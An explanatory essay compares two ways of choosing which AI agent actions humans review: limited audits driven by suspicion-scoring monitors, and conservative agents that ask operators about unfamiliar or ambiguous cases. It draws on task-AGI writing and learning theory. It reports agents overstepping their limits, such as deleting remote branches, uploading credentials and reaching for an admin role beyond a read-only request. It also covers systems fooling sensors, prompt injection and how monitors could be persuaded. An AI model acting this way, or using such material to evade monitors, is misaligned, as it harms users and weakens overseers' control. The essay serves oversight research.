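# Limited human audits of AI actions compared with conservatism and asking operators about edge cases

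## What decides which of an AI agent's actions a human sees?

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and placing orders. Its operator is the person or team that gives it instructions and can approve or reject its actions. Human oversight means that a person checks what the agent does and can stop it. When a chatbot answers one question at a time, the user checks each answer more or less automatically by reading it. But an agent may take hundreds of actions between human messages, and nobody reads them all.

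*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that approving each action becomes impossible as chains of actions grow longer, so oversight has to consist of human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive or reversible an action is.

Even where a person could in theory approve every action, their attention runs out. By default, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks (or until recently asked) its user before it runs a command or modifies a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which adds that developers face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. Most of the requests probably concern harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, but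 Anthropic suspects that many people click without reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the person supervising an agent is also trying to get their own work done with it, while following a large and very mixed stream of information about its steps.

AI safety researchers have proposed two ways to choose which actions a person sees. The agent itself can stop and ask, or something outside the agent can pick out actions that look suspicious.

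### The agent that asks

The idea of an agent that asks its operators about edge cases comes from work on task AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and a task AGI is an AGI designed for limited tasks set by its operators, not for open-ended goals. The standard example, from *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), is that an operator should be able to tell a task AGI to just paint all cars pink.

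It is hard to get a powerful agent to "just" paint the cars pink. It could fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, or paint everything in sight to be sure of covering anything that might count as a car. It could paint the cars white and put them under pink light because white paint is cheaper, or build self-replicating nanomachines that keep replicating after the job is done. Yudkowsky also wants it to avoid running people over, avoid using poisonous paint, and stop safely when someone presses a button. No operator would think to specify all of this in the order.

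*Task-directed AGI*, an article on the website Arbital, defines tasks as goals that can be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources. It contrasts a task AGI with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. A task AGI can ask questions before and during a task because the people who gave the order are still around. If it doesn't know whether toy cars count, it can ask before it starts painting. If it comes across a museum's only surviving 1890s motor carriage halfway through, it can stop and ask again. Arbital notes that the agent must first recognise that the situation is ambiguous, so an agent that never considers that "car" might exclude toys will paint them without asking.

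A query is a question the agent asks an operator before acting. Queries pair naturally with conservatism, which means staying close to cases and plans already approved and treating anything unlike them as not approved. How an agent could decide which cases are similar enough is a separate technical problem. A conservative agent painting a car would buy paint and spray it on, because that is how people paint cars, and would not use nanotechnology. If no familiar plan will work, the agent can still ask about an unfamiliar one. Yudkowsky proposes that it flag the unfamiliar steps of a plan for the user, and in particular that it ask before developing any new technology or taking any new resources.

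Asking a human takes human time. In the discussion under Arbital's page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that an agent which needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision would soon be impractical. He suggested a variant that consults the human only with small probability, and otherwise predicts what the human would have said and acts on the prediction. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get predictions of human judgement complete enough to rely on, and thought it plausibly a lot easier to build a cautious agent that avoids large effects and reports the ones it expects. Their disagreement was about agents that did not yet exist, but it still applies to current ones, because any scheme for saving human time needs a substitute for the missing human answer.

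### The outside monitor

AI control starts from the possibility that the agent is untrustworthy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) compares the agent to an untrusted insider in an organisation's computer systems. A separate monitor gives the agent's actions suspicion scores, and humans audit a limited number of the highest-scoring actions.

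An audit here is a human check of an action that something other than the agent chose for checking. "Review" covers both audits and queries, since both end with a person looking at an action. Escalation means sending an action to a person for review, and the review budget is the number of reviews people can do in a given period. If a team's agents take 10,000 actions a day and the team can look properly at 50, its review budget is 50 a day and it sees one action in 200.

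### Where the two approaches part

Asking operators and auditing actions differ in who flags an action, what the flag measures, whether the number of reviews is capped, and what happens to actions that nobody reviews. Real systems often combine the two methods, but these differences are clearer when the methods are considered separately.

Which actions a human sees depends partly on who flags them. An agent has information about its own work that an outsider lacks, such as whether it guessed. Auto mode, the newer setting in Claude Code, replaces most approval requests with a monitor, a second model that checks actions before they run. The monitor gets little beyond the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. Without those explanations, if the agent cancels a job called "abc123"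 that the user never mentioned, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. The agent could clear this up by reporting that it guessed, but the human would then be relying on the agent to do so.

Some designs put an outside filter on the agent's questions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a system in which a component requests human input when it encounters uncertainty, and a coordinating program decides whether to send the request to a human.

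The most important difference for this comparison is what gets flagged. A conservative agent flags what is unfamiliar or what it can interpret in two ways, while a suspicion score is supposed to pick up apparent malice. Shah and colleagues explain this choice by distinguishing misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent (on a very broad reading of "knowingly"), from mistakes, where it causes harm without realising it. Their defences concentrate on misalignment and on deliberate misuse by people. For mistakes, they recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, and they judge severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely.

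That is a reasonable division of labour for Shah and colleagues' subject, harm to humanity as a whole, but it fits everyday problems badly. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, and the examples it gives include deleting remote copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's login credential to an internal computing cluster, and attempting to change the structure of a live database. It attributes all of these to overeager models, which were trying to help but went further than the user intended. Shah and colleagues' own description of monitoring also extends beyond malice. In their plan, a cheap monitor passes "the most suspicious or unclear cases" to more capable and expensive ones, and many unclear cases have nothing to do with bad intent.

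Limited audits cap the number of reviews, whereas Yudkowsky's list of requirements sets no limit on how many questions the agent may ask. A conservative agent refers every action outside the approved cases to the operator, whether there are two that day or two hundred. If audits instead rank actions by how suspicious they are and review the top 50 each day, the operator sees 50 whether few or many are suspicious. On a bad day, the 51st action goes unreviewed, even though it may be worse than anything the auditors saw the day before.

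In practice, questions are limited too, because someone has to answer them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a procurement manager with several agents, each working on a different purchase and each liable to lack information it needs. Whether one agent should interrupt depends on whether the manager is free and on what the other agents need. An agent that has done everything it can without the missing information should count its failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask. Giving an agent more work that it can do independently may lead it to ask sooner, and so add to the manager's load. Presumably, waiting for an answer is less of a problem when the agent has other work to do. The paper also mentions customer-service agents at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose escalation thresholds can change when staffing is tight, so that the number of staff affects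 which questions reach a human.

When nobody reviews an unfamiliar action, a conservative agent waits for approval, whereas under limited audits any action below the threshold for review generally goes ahead. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) finds both defaults in working systems. Some systems pause the agent before every potentially consequential action. Others let it act and show a person the results before it continues, or let it run freely until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence.

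If an agent asks a human only after it has done something irreversible, the exchange "is notification rather than control" (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026). An audit after the event has the same limit. It can't recall an email, but it can help to undo other damage or stop the agent from doing the same thing again.

Auto mode falls between the two defaults. The monitor allows or blocks actions without waiting for a person. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions from 14 August 2026, and announced on 22 October that most of its other Claude apps would follow on those plans. For users who had not chosen a setting, actions that used to need approval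 now run unless the monitor blocks them.

### Malice, novelty, ambiguity and stakes

People call an action "risky" when someone ought to check it, but the word covers at least four properties that can occur separately.

Malice is the intention to do something the operator would object to. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that confidently gives an answer it knows is wrong, in a way that survives human scrutiny. The malice can also come from a third party, as in a prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and an agent that reads them starts working for the attacker. The software developer Simon Willison, writing in August 2026, treats this as a separate problem from agents that do damage by accident, and it worries him more.

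Novelty, or how much an action or situation differs from the cases already approved or seen, is a poor guide to harm if used alone. If the car-painting agent tries a brand of pink paint that no operator has ever approved, and does so on a scrap of sheet metal, the action is novel but no cause for concern. A familiar action can also be harmful because of something the agent doesn't know. Shah and colleagues illustrate mistakes with an agent that runs a power grid and doesn't know that one transmission line needs maintenance. The agent may send the kind of load it has sent safely down that line many times before, burn the line out and cause a power cut.

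An instruction is ambiguous when it has two or more plausible readings that call for different actions. In a case Anthropic adapted from its log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of code). The agent targeted the remote branches, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Deleting old branches is routine work, and the agent had no hostile purpose.

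Thinking harder would not necessarily have helped it either. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* explains why with an old fable about a neural network that was supposed to detect tanks in photographs of a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, and the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. "Tanks" and "sunny weather" fit the training photographs equally well. Nothing in the photographs shows which was meant, so the machine has to get that information from the person who knows.

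An action's stakes depend on how much damage it could do and how hard it would be to reverse. Anthropic has graded sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 is deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, since a user may deliberately order something dangerous. *Agent-Native Applications* similarly distinguishes between human input that is sometimes needed because of the consequences and input that is sometimes needed because the agent might otherwise waste a lot of effort on the wrong thing. For example, someone who asks for "a shorter report" may want fewer pages or fewer topics, and a wrong guess wastes their afternoon.

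A monitor has to infer all of this from outward signs, and the signs overlap. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent was asked for read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and auto mode stopped it. An agent trying to seize control might do the same. Anthropic's description of the case gives no sign of that aim, and the monitor didn't need evidence of it, because it compared the role with the request and found that they didn't match. A score for apparent malice might well have put that action near the top of the list too. There would have been much less evidence for such a score in the case of the old branches, where an agent with no bad intent was using an ordinary command for roughly the purpose the user had named.

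## How does a conservative agent recognise an unfamiliar or ambiguous case?

The agent that set out to delete the old remote branches could have asked its user first, but only if it had noticed a reason to ask. It could have noticed that no operator had ever approved deleting a remote branch, or that the instruction had a second reading. Work on task AGI treats unfamiliar cases and ambiguous instructions as separate problems, because an agent can find a case familiar and still misunderstand what its operator meant.

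### A narrow boundary around the examples

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* starts with a guessing game with numbers. One player has a category in mind. The other names numbers and is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. At least four rules fit those answers.

| Rule | What it accepts besides the four examples |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many numbers, including −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹ |
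| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15 and 17 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 11 and 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Nothing |

A learning program usually prefers the simplest rule that fits, which here is "all odd numbers". It would then accept −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which have little in common with 3 and 19 except being odd. At the other extreme, a rule that accepts only the four listed numbers is useless, because an agent that followed it could never do anything new. A conservative concept is a fairly simple rule between these extremes that accepts as few cases as possible. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" qualifies, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" is even narrower but slightly more complicated.

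How complicated a rule is depends on what the learner already knows. Emma Borhanian, a reader of Yudkowsky's version of the example, doubted that the list of four numbers was more complex than the rule about primes. She thought a learner would need to see more numbers before it was worth bringing in the definition of a prime. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) go further and say they don't know whether conservative concepts are a natural kind. There may be no single well-defined middle between the simplest rule and the smallest one.

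Statistical inference sometimes favours the narrow rule on its own. Suppose the first player had picked the four examples at random from the category. There are 50 odd numbers between 1 and 100 but only nine between 3 and 19, so these draws are (50/9)⁴, or about 950, times more likely under the narrower rule. But this reasoning fails if the learner chose the numbers and the other player only said yes or no, as in the guessing game. An agent's history of approvals mostly arises the same way, since the agent proposes actions and the operator agrees. That history doesn't show where the operator would have started saying no, so designers have to build in the preference for narrow rules.

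### The burrito problem

The burrito problem is to get a task AGI to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. The operator shows it five burritos and five things that aren't burritos. If none of the ten contains poison, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not mention poison. The operator could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the agent might then learn to avoid botulinum and not ricin. After a ricin example, it might still use radioactive iodine-131. The operator would have to think of every poison in advance, along with every other way a burrito can go wrong. A conservative rule reduces the number of dangers the operator has to think of. The five good burritos happen to contain no poison, so a sixth that closely resembles them probably won't either.

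A system that searches hard for the best way to meet a goal tends to end up with odd extremes, so an agent putting ricin in a burrito is less unlikely than it may seem. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that when a goal depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. In their own example, a system shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects might make extremely tiny screwdrivers, because those are cheaper and easier to produce. Looking for the object that a classifier most confidently labels a screwdriver doesn't help, since neural networks also give confident labels to very strange inputs.

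Staying close to the examples doesn't fix a bad goal. Arbital discusses an early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as the sort of outcome it should bring about. With the simplest concept of a smile, a powerful AI might turn all the matter it could reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. With a conservative concept, it would accept only smiles on real people who were feeling pleasure. If it also planned conservatively, it might produce those smiles by giving people existing drugs such as heroin, and breed more people through ordinary pregnancy. Arbital fairly counts this as closer to the intended goal, but nobody would want it.

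Two burritos can look identical to a camera even if only one is poisonous, so a boundary around pictures of burritos would admit both. Arbital therefore proposes drawing the boundary around the causes of what the agent senses, meaning the objects that, according to the agent's model of the world, were in front of the camera. In a comment under Yudkowsky's list, Paul Christiano relays a real example of this problem from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, in which a robot placed a block so that it looked to the cameras as if it were in a slot when it was far away. Christiano thought Finn's team had fixed this by adding data on the position of the robot's joints.

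Adding sensors is unlikely to work against a much more capable agent, which might fool all of them at once. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has to put food in a room containing a camera, a scale and a person with a button. The training labels fit delivering a sandwich, but they also fit holding a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, putting a rock of the right weight on the scale and tricking the person into pressing the button.

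Their tentative proposal starts from a state of the world, G, in which there is certainly a sandwich. The system summarises any state S as a short list of numbers, φ(S), and scores it by closeness to G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

The designers choose φ so that it helps to predict what the system would observe after various actions. If the camera moved, a real sandwich would still look like one, while the picture would turn out to be paper, so φ should separate the two. The system could still defeat this test by plugging its sensors into a virtual world that displayed a sandwich whatever it did. To block this, the designers could require φ to change slowly. Just before the system enters the virtual world, it can still turn back and see that there is no sandwich, so φ should be far from φ(G). If φ can only change slowly, it should still be far from φ(G) just after the system enters. Taylor and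 colleagues think this idea is worth exploring, but they had not formalised it.

### Conservative plans

A task AGI that knows what a burrito is still has to choose how to make one. As with painting cars, a conservative plan uses the usual methods, so the agent would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build a nanomachine. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI watches human players run around in a video game, then has to design an agent that moves a box across a room. The agent can fly, but under a conservative plan it stays on the ground, as the human players did.

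A designer can ask the agent to look for plans with few or no unfamiliar steps, or let it make the plan that seems best and report the unfamiliar steps to the operator. Avoiding unfamiliar steps takes none of the operator's time but rules out some good plans. If the nanomachine really would have a lower impact and fewer side effects than any other way of making the burrito, an agent that only avoids unfamiliar steps would miss it. An agent that reports them could still use the nanomachine if the operator approved, but this takes the operator's time and relies on the operator to understand the step. The two approaches are easy to combine. For example, an agent that updates a website could use the script its team always uses, and ask only when the script can't do the job.

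Conservative planning could also catch failures of other safety measures. If a measure meant to limit an agent's impact had a loophole, and the agent planned to turn everything in reach into pink cars, the plan would include steps such as taking stars apart for material. No operator has approved anything like that, so the agent wouldn't go ahead with the step automatically.

Checking a plan step by step can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose an operator has often approved exporting the customer list, compressing files and emailing attachments to suppliers. An agent could then email the customer list to a supplier without taking any unfamiliar step. The agent would have to compare whole plans to catch this, but almost every plan is new in some respect, so it would also need to judge well which differences matter.

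### When the examples fit more than one idea

Ambiguity is harder to spot than novelty because an ambiguous case may look entirely familiar. The usual example is the fable of the tank detector that learned to recognise bright, sunny pictures instead of tanks.

The story is almost certainly untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions going back to 1992. In some, the network sorts American tanks from Soviet ones, in another it tells morning from afternoon by the shadows, and in another someone had developed two rolls of film differently. The essay traces the story to a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked about early neural-network research at a conference in the 1960s. It concludes that the fable exaggerates a real problem and that people should use real examples.

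*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) cites a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and then do worse on untreated patients. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes such shortcuts as common across machine learning benchmarks, including reliance on image textures, backgrounds and rare words.

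A conservative learner with the tank photographs would accept only pictures with both a tank and sunshine, because those count whether the operator meant tanks or sunshine. Taylor and colleagues suggest defining conservative concepts this way, as the set of unambiguously positive cases. This is safe, but the learner would reject every tank on a cloudy day. It could do better by asking the operator about one. In the guessing game, asking about 9 similarly separates the odd numbers from the primes, and asking about 21 tests whether the category stops at 19.

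Asking about borderline cases, the obvious choice, can make matters worse by making a wrong concept more precise. Suppose a tank detector has learned to classify pictures by their brightness. Its borderline cases are pictures of medium brightness, so it might generate some fields of random pixels at that level and ask whether they count as tanks. The operator sees no tank in any of them and correctly answers no each time. From these answers, the detector learns that only very bright pictures count.

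What it needs to ask is which concept the operator meant. It could ask in words whether the point was tanks or sunshine, or it could show a picture on which the two ideas disagree, such as a tank under clouds. Either way it must have both ideas in the first place. That is why Yudkowsky wants the learner to look for every fairly simple concept that fits the data, even when one of them is much simpler than the rest. (Learners of the "knows what it knows" type, for instance, give an answer only when all their remaining hypotheses agree.)

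Lee and colleagues built an image classifier with two outputs, or heads, which share most of a neural network. In their running example, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, and both heads have to label them correctly. On new, unlabelled pictures, a penalty pushes the heads towards statistically independent answers, so that knowing one head's answer tells you as little as possible about the other's. (Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work, because one head could reverse the other's answers while relying on the same feature.) Ideally, one head ends up classifying animals and the other backgrounds. The program then finds the new pictures on which they disagree most and asks a human to label a few, though one picture of a cow in a desert can be enough. It keeps the head that gets more of them right.

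They tested this on bird photographs in which, during training, waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land. Their two-headed classifier was right 82.4% of the time on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. A pair of independently trained networks scored 34.8% on its worst combination, and using human labels to choose between the two networks raised that only to 36.0%. Independently trained networks tend to learn the same simple features, so comparing the answers of several ordinary copies of a model is a poor way to discover an ambiguity. In tests where the misleading feature fitted the training labels perfectly, the two-headed classifier did better with four human labels than two other methods did with 128. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports similar success with another method based on disagreement, in a setting where older methods failed.

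These results are encouraging, but the method needs unlabelled pictures in which the coincidence breaks down, such as a photo of a cow in a desert. It also isn't always the best method. On one test with celebrity faces, with tuning for the worst-off group, it scored 55.0% on that group, while a rival scored 81.1%. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that handle both images and text on examples with misleading features. The models got better at handling unseen misleading features but worse on ordinary pictures.

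Recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method that removes misleading correlations better than earlier ones. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting them as a significant challenge for methods that examine a model's internal workings, and warns that more varied data may not be enough. Whether a correlation is misleading also depends on what the operator wants, since a network that relies on brightness would be a failure for an operator who wanted to detect tanks but a success for one who wanted to sort photographs by weather.

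### Too many questions

An agent that takes every possible reading seriously may never stop asking questions. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines training a system on real cases of happy people, rated high, and real cases of pointless suffering, rated low. The simplest lesson might be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and the system might then build animatronic dolls that imitate happiness. The trainers could easily fail to think of including such dolls as bad examples, so the system has to identify what its examples leave unclear and ask about it. Soares worries that it would spend the first week asking about wind patterns and the second about differences in elevation, and that the programmers would lose interest long before it asked whether the people needed brains.

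The agent has so many questions partly because irrelevant features can fit its labelled examples by accident. Suppose the agent in the burrito problem has ten labelled objects and can also observe 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss. The probability that a given feature perfectly separates the burritos from the other objects, in one direction or the other, is 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512, so about 20 irrelevant features will fit by accident. With twenty labelled objects, the expected number falls to about 0.02. More examples therefore soon remove the accidental fits, but they don't help with features that never vary. For example, however large the training set was, every happy person in it had a brain and no burrito contained ricin.

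The agent therefore needs some idea of which gaps matter to people. Soares suggests studying how humans learn concepts from a few examples. He also notes that a system with a good enough model of its operators might already be able to infer that they care more about brains than about wind patterns. The difficulty would be making it use that knowledge correctly. Today's language models have presumably learned this much about people from human writing, which makes Soares's wind-pattern example less worrying than it was in 2015, but they still may not ask the right question during a task.

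### Loopholes inside the boundary

An agent that never leaves a conservative boundary still chooses among the cases inside it. Suppose the example burritos contained chicken of various ages and rice with various cooking times, and the agent's rule allows anything within those ranges. The cheapest permitted burrito might then combine the oldest chicken with the least-cooked rice, although no single example had both. Arbital makes the general point that even a simple and conservative concept may include some dangerous cases, and that an agent optimising hard enough for something else, such as low cost, may find them. Anyone who relies on conservatism to keep a very capable agent safe needs a version with no loopholes.

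Arbital offers two possible remedies. The agent could flag unfamiliar steps and results for the operator, which has the usual problems of relying on a person's check. Or the definition of conservatism could exclude any case that is the only one inside the boundary with the property the agent was searching for. The cheapest permitted burrito, for example, would become suspect for being the cheapest. But any event an agent plans is special in at least one way, because the agent planned it, so it isn't obvious how to stop this definition from excluding everything.

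Another remedy is to search less hard. Taylor and colleagues describe a "quantilizer", which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of possible actions. If one in a million possible burritos is dangerous, then even if all the dangerous ones fall in the best 1%, a random pick is dangerous at most once in 10,000 times. An agent that always took the single best option might choose a dangerous one every time. But designers have to specify a starting pool in which dangerous actions are rare and a random pick from the best 1% is likely to accomplish the task.

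### Does conservatism need separate work?

Christiano (2016) thought that designers could leave most of this to ordinary learning. He felt hopeless about the case where the agent has some labelled burritos and people simply hope it will extend the idea to new cases as intended. In the other case he considers, people have a burrito judge, a process they can actually run to decide whether an object is a burrito, and "burrito" means whatever the judge would accept given enough time. An agent rewarded for each accepted burrito does well by making definite burritos. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the agent should learn it without any special work on conservatism.

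Yudkowsky replied that generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed much simpler than defining an ideal standard that covered every detectable poison. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a judge that the agent couldn't take over, or fool with a poison unknown to the judge's builders. Christiano agreed that the judge would be tough to build if it had to be extremely powerful. If it only had to be modestly more powerful than the agent, he thought the extra resources would be manageable. A judge that checks 1% of the burritos, using 50 times the resources it takes to make one, increases total resource use by only half. He thought the second case was more likely but wasn't certain, and he said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

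Yudkowsky gave his main reason for separate work to a different commenter, who had asked whether a conservative concept was just a simple classifier that avoids accepting the wrong things. Every classifier is meant to do that, he answered. The trouble is that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, in which case the agent doesn't have the information to work out what people meant. Another reader of the Arbital page tried to put the idea of a cautious classifier into a formula, roughly as follows:

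loss = 100(1 − λ) × (share of bad cases accepted) + (1 − λ) × (share of good cases rejected) + λ × (complexity of the rule)

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much simplicity counts, and accepting a bad case is penalised 100 times as heavily as rejecting a good one. In the guessing game, "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven labelled numbers, so both error terms are zero and the simplest rule still wins even if the penalty rises from 100 to a million. To get a narrow rule, a designer has to penalise every case the rule accepts, labelled or not. This supports Yudkowsky's view, at least where the agent has only a fixed set of labels.

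In a comment under Yudkowsky's list, Christiano suggested another method, which doesn't need a judge. The agent could spread its belief over several possible meanings of "burrito" and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. In the guessing game, suppose for illustration that it gives 40% to all odd numbers, 30% to the odd numbers from 3 to 19, 20% to the primes in that range and 10% to the bare list. Then 7 has a 90% chance of belonging, 9 has 70% and 9⁹⁹⁹ has 40%, so the agent stays near the examples. This only works if the agent considers the narrower meanings. If every meaning it considers allows ricin, it will be confident that a poisoned burrito counts as a burrito.

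The dispute depends a good deal on whether a reliable judge is available. A judge that examines new burritos during training can reveal an ambiguity that the original labels did not resolve. A developer can also use a judge to train a programming agent, but that judge will have had no contact with the particular user who wants old branches cleaned up, and may not know which branches they mean.

### Answering "ambiguous"

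Later researchers asked what a conservative learner could guarantee in automated ontology identification, which means finding a human concept inside a predictive model without a person having to analyse the model's internals. The learner answers a question such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" It must never answer yes when the truth is no, but the reverse error is allowed. Always answering no would meet this requirement, so the learner must also answer yes in at least one case beyond those that people can judge.

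Because every yes is true, the researchers can add the new cases to the training examples and train again. If they can always find a model that adds at least one more case, they end up with a learner that answers the question correctly everywhere, having started from a few easy examples. They found no formal contradiction in this, but they doubted it was possible because extending a concept to strange situations requires knowing what people care about. For example, a diamond turned into its mirror image, down to the molecules, is still a good diamond, but a dog changed in the same way would look healthy and then starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Labels for ordinary diamonds and dogs don't contain that difference.

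Commenters criticised the demand for certainty. If each round of learning were 99% reliable, and the rounds were independent, the chance of completing 100 without a mistake would be about 37%. One commenter proposed that the learner classify the easy cases and some of the hard ones, and answer "ambiguous" for the rest. A planner could still get a lot done, since it needs to find only one plan under which the diamond is clearly safe. But the learner would have to know when to answer "ambiguous", and if it has learned from diamonds that mirror images are harmless, it may fail to label the dog ambiguous.

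## How many questions must an agent ask to stay safe?

A learner could avoid every mistake by answering "ambiguous" to everything, but it would be useless. Learning theorists have worked out how often a learner must say it doesn't know, or ask for help, before it can act mostly on its own. It may need to ask only a handful of questions or one at almost every step, depending on how complicated the world is and what the learner already knows about it.

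### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that starts with a set of hypotheses, H, one of which is true. At each step, the learner receives an input, which an adversary may choose. It must either predict the output to within ε or say "I don't know", in which case it observes the output. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay within a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

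One of their examples is a bar with a group of regular customers. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict each evening whether there will be a fight, but doesn't know who these two people are.

Suppose there are three customers, Ann, Bob and Cat, which gives six hypotheses about who is the instigator and who is the peacemaker. On Monday only Ann comes in. Two of the six hypotheses predict a fight, so the learner says "I don't know". A fight breaks out, so Ann must be the instigator, and either Bob or Cat is the peacemaker. On Tuesday Bob and Cat come in without Ann. Both remaining hypotheses predict no fight, so the learner does too, although it has never seen those two together. On Wednesday Ann comes in with Bob. The hypotheses disagree, so the learner says "I don't know" again. Another fight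 breaks out, so Cat must be the peacemaker, and the learner never needs to ask again.

Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so this method needs at most |H| − 1 of them. With 20 customers there are 380 hypotheses, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 379 times. If it memorised the result for each group of customers separately, it might have to say it more than a million times.

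Some kinds of rule take far more questions. Suppose an action is acceptable only if certain conditions from a list of n all hold, and the learner has to find out which ones matter. Li and colleagues note that a learner that must never be wrong may need to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times, or about a million times for 40 conditions. A learner that may make mistakes can answer "no" whenever it is unsure, and will be wrong at most n + 1 times, or 41 times for 40 conditions. It errs only by refusing acceptable actions, which an operator may not mind much, but someone has to tell it about each mistake. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners that may both make mistakes and say "I don't know".

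Inconsistent answers also raise the number of questions. If an operator approves the same request on some days and rejects it on others, learning how often they approve it is like estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. To estimate that rate within ε with confidence 1 − δ, a learner needs (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses, which is 738 for an estimate within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

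The guarantee of accuracy fails if the true rule isn't among the hypotheses. Suppose the category in the guessing game is really the odd numbers from 3 to 99, but the learner considers only the four rules listed earlier. Only "all odd numbers" includes 21, so the learner doesn't know whether 21 belongs. When told that it does, the learner drops the other three rules and confidently accepts 101, which is wrong. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem.

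They designed the framework to help agents explore. In their navigation example, a program that guesses the cost of untried roads could keep taking a route that costs 13 and never discover one that costs 12. A program that identifies which costs it can't work out would try the unknown road. A conservative agent also needs to identify what it can't work out, but it would stay off the road until it had asked someone.

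### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent that assumes untried actions might turn out badly. The paper adapts the design of an earlier, optimistic agent, which explored because it assumed such actions might turn out well.

The agent keeps a large set of world-models. Each one predicts what the agent will observe, and what reward it will receive, after any series of actions. The agent gives every model a weight and updates the weights as evidence comes in. At each step it takes the models with the greatest weights until together they hold more than a share β of the total. It then chooses the plan π whose worst expected reward among those models is highest:

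π = argmax over plans of [ min over the chosen models ν of V(π, ν) ]

V(π, ν) is the reward, from 0 to 1, that the agent would expect from plan π if model ν were true. The table gives invented values for an agent that must clean up old branches and has only two plans.

| Possible state of the world | Weight | Delete the remote branches | Delete only the local copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the branches | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
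| A colleague would mind slightly | 25% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A colleague would lose work | 12% | 0 | 0.5 |
| The user and a colleague would both lose work | 3% | 0 | 0 |

With β at 0.8, the agent considers only the top two rows and deletes the remote branches. With β at 0.95, it also considers the third row, where deleting the remote branches is worth 0, so it deletes only the local copies. With β at 0.98, it considers all four rows. Both plans now have a worst case of 0, so it asks its mentor, a trusted adviser who chooses the action for it.

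The agent also asks when the mentor might do much better. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and works out what the mentor would earn in that world. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent asks. This rule stops the agent from settling for a safe but poor plan when the mentor may know a better one.

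Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, and let w(E) be the weight that the agent initially gives to a particular gloomy model. In that model everything works as it really does, except that the reward drops to 0 for ever once E happens. Then:

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w(E)

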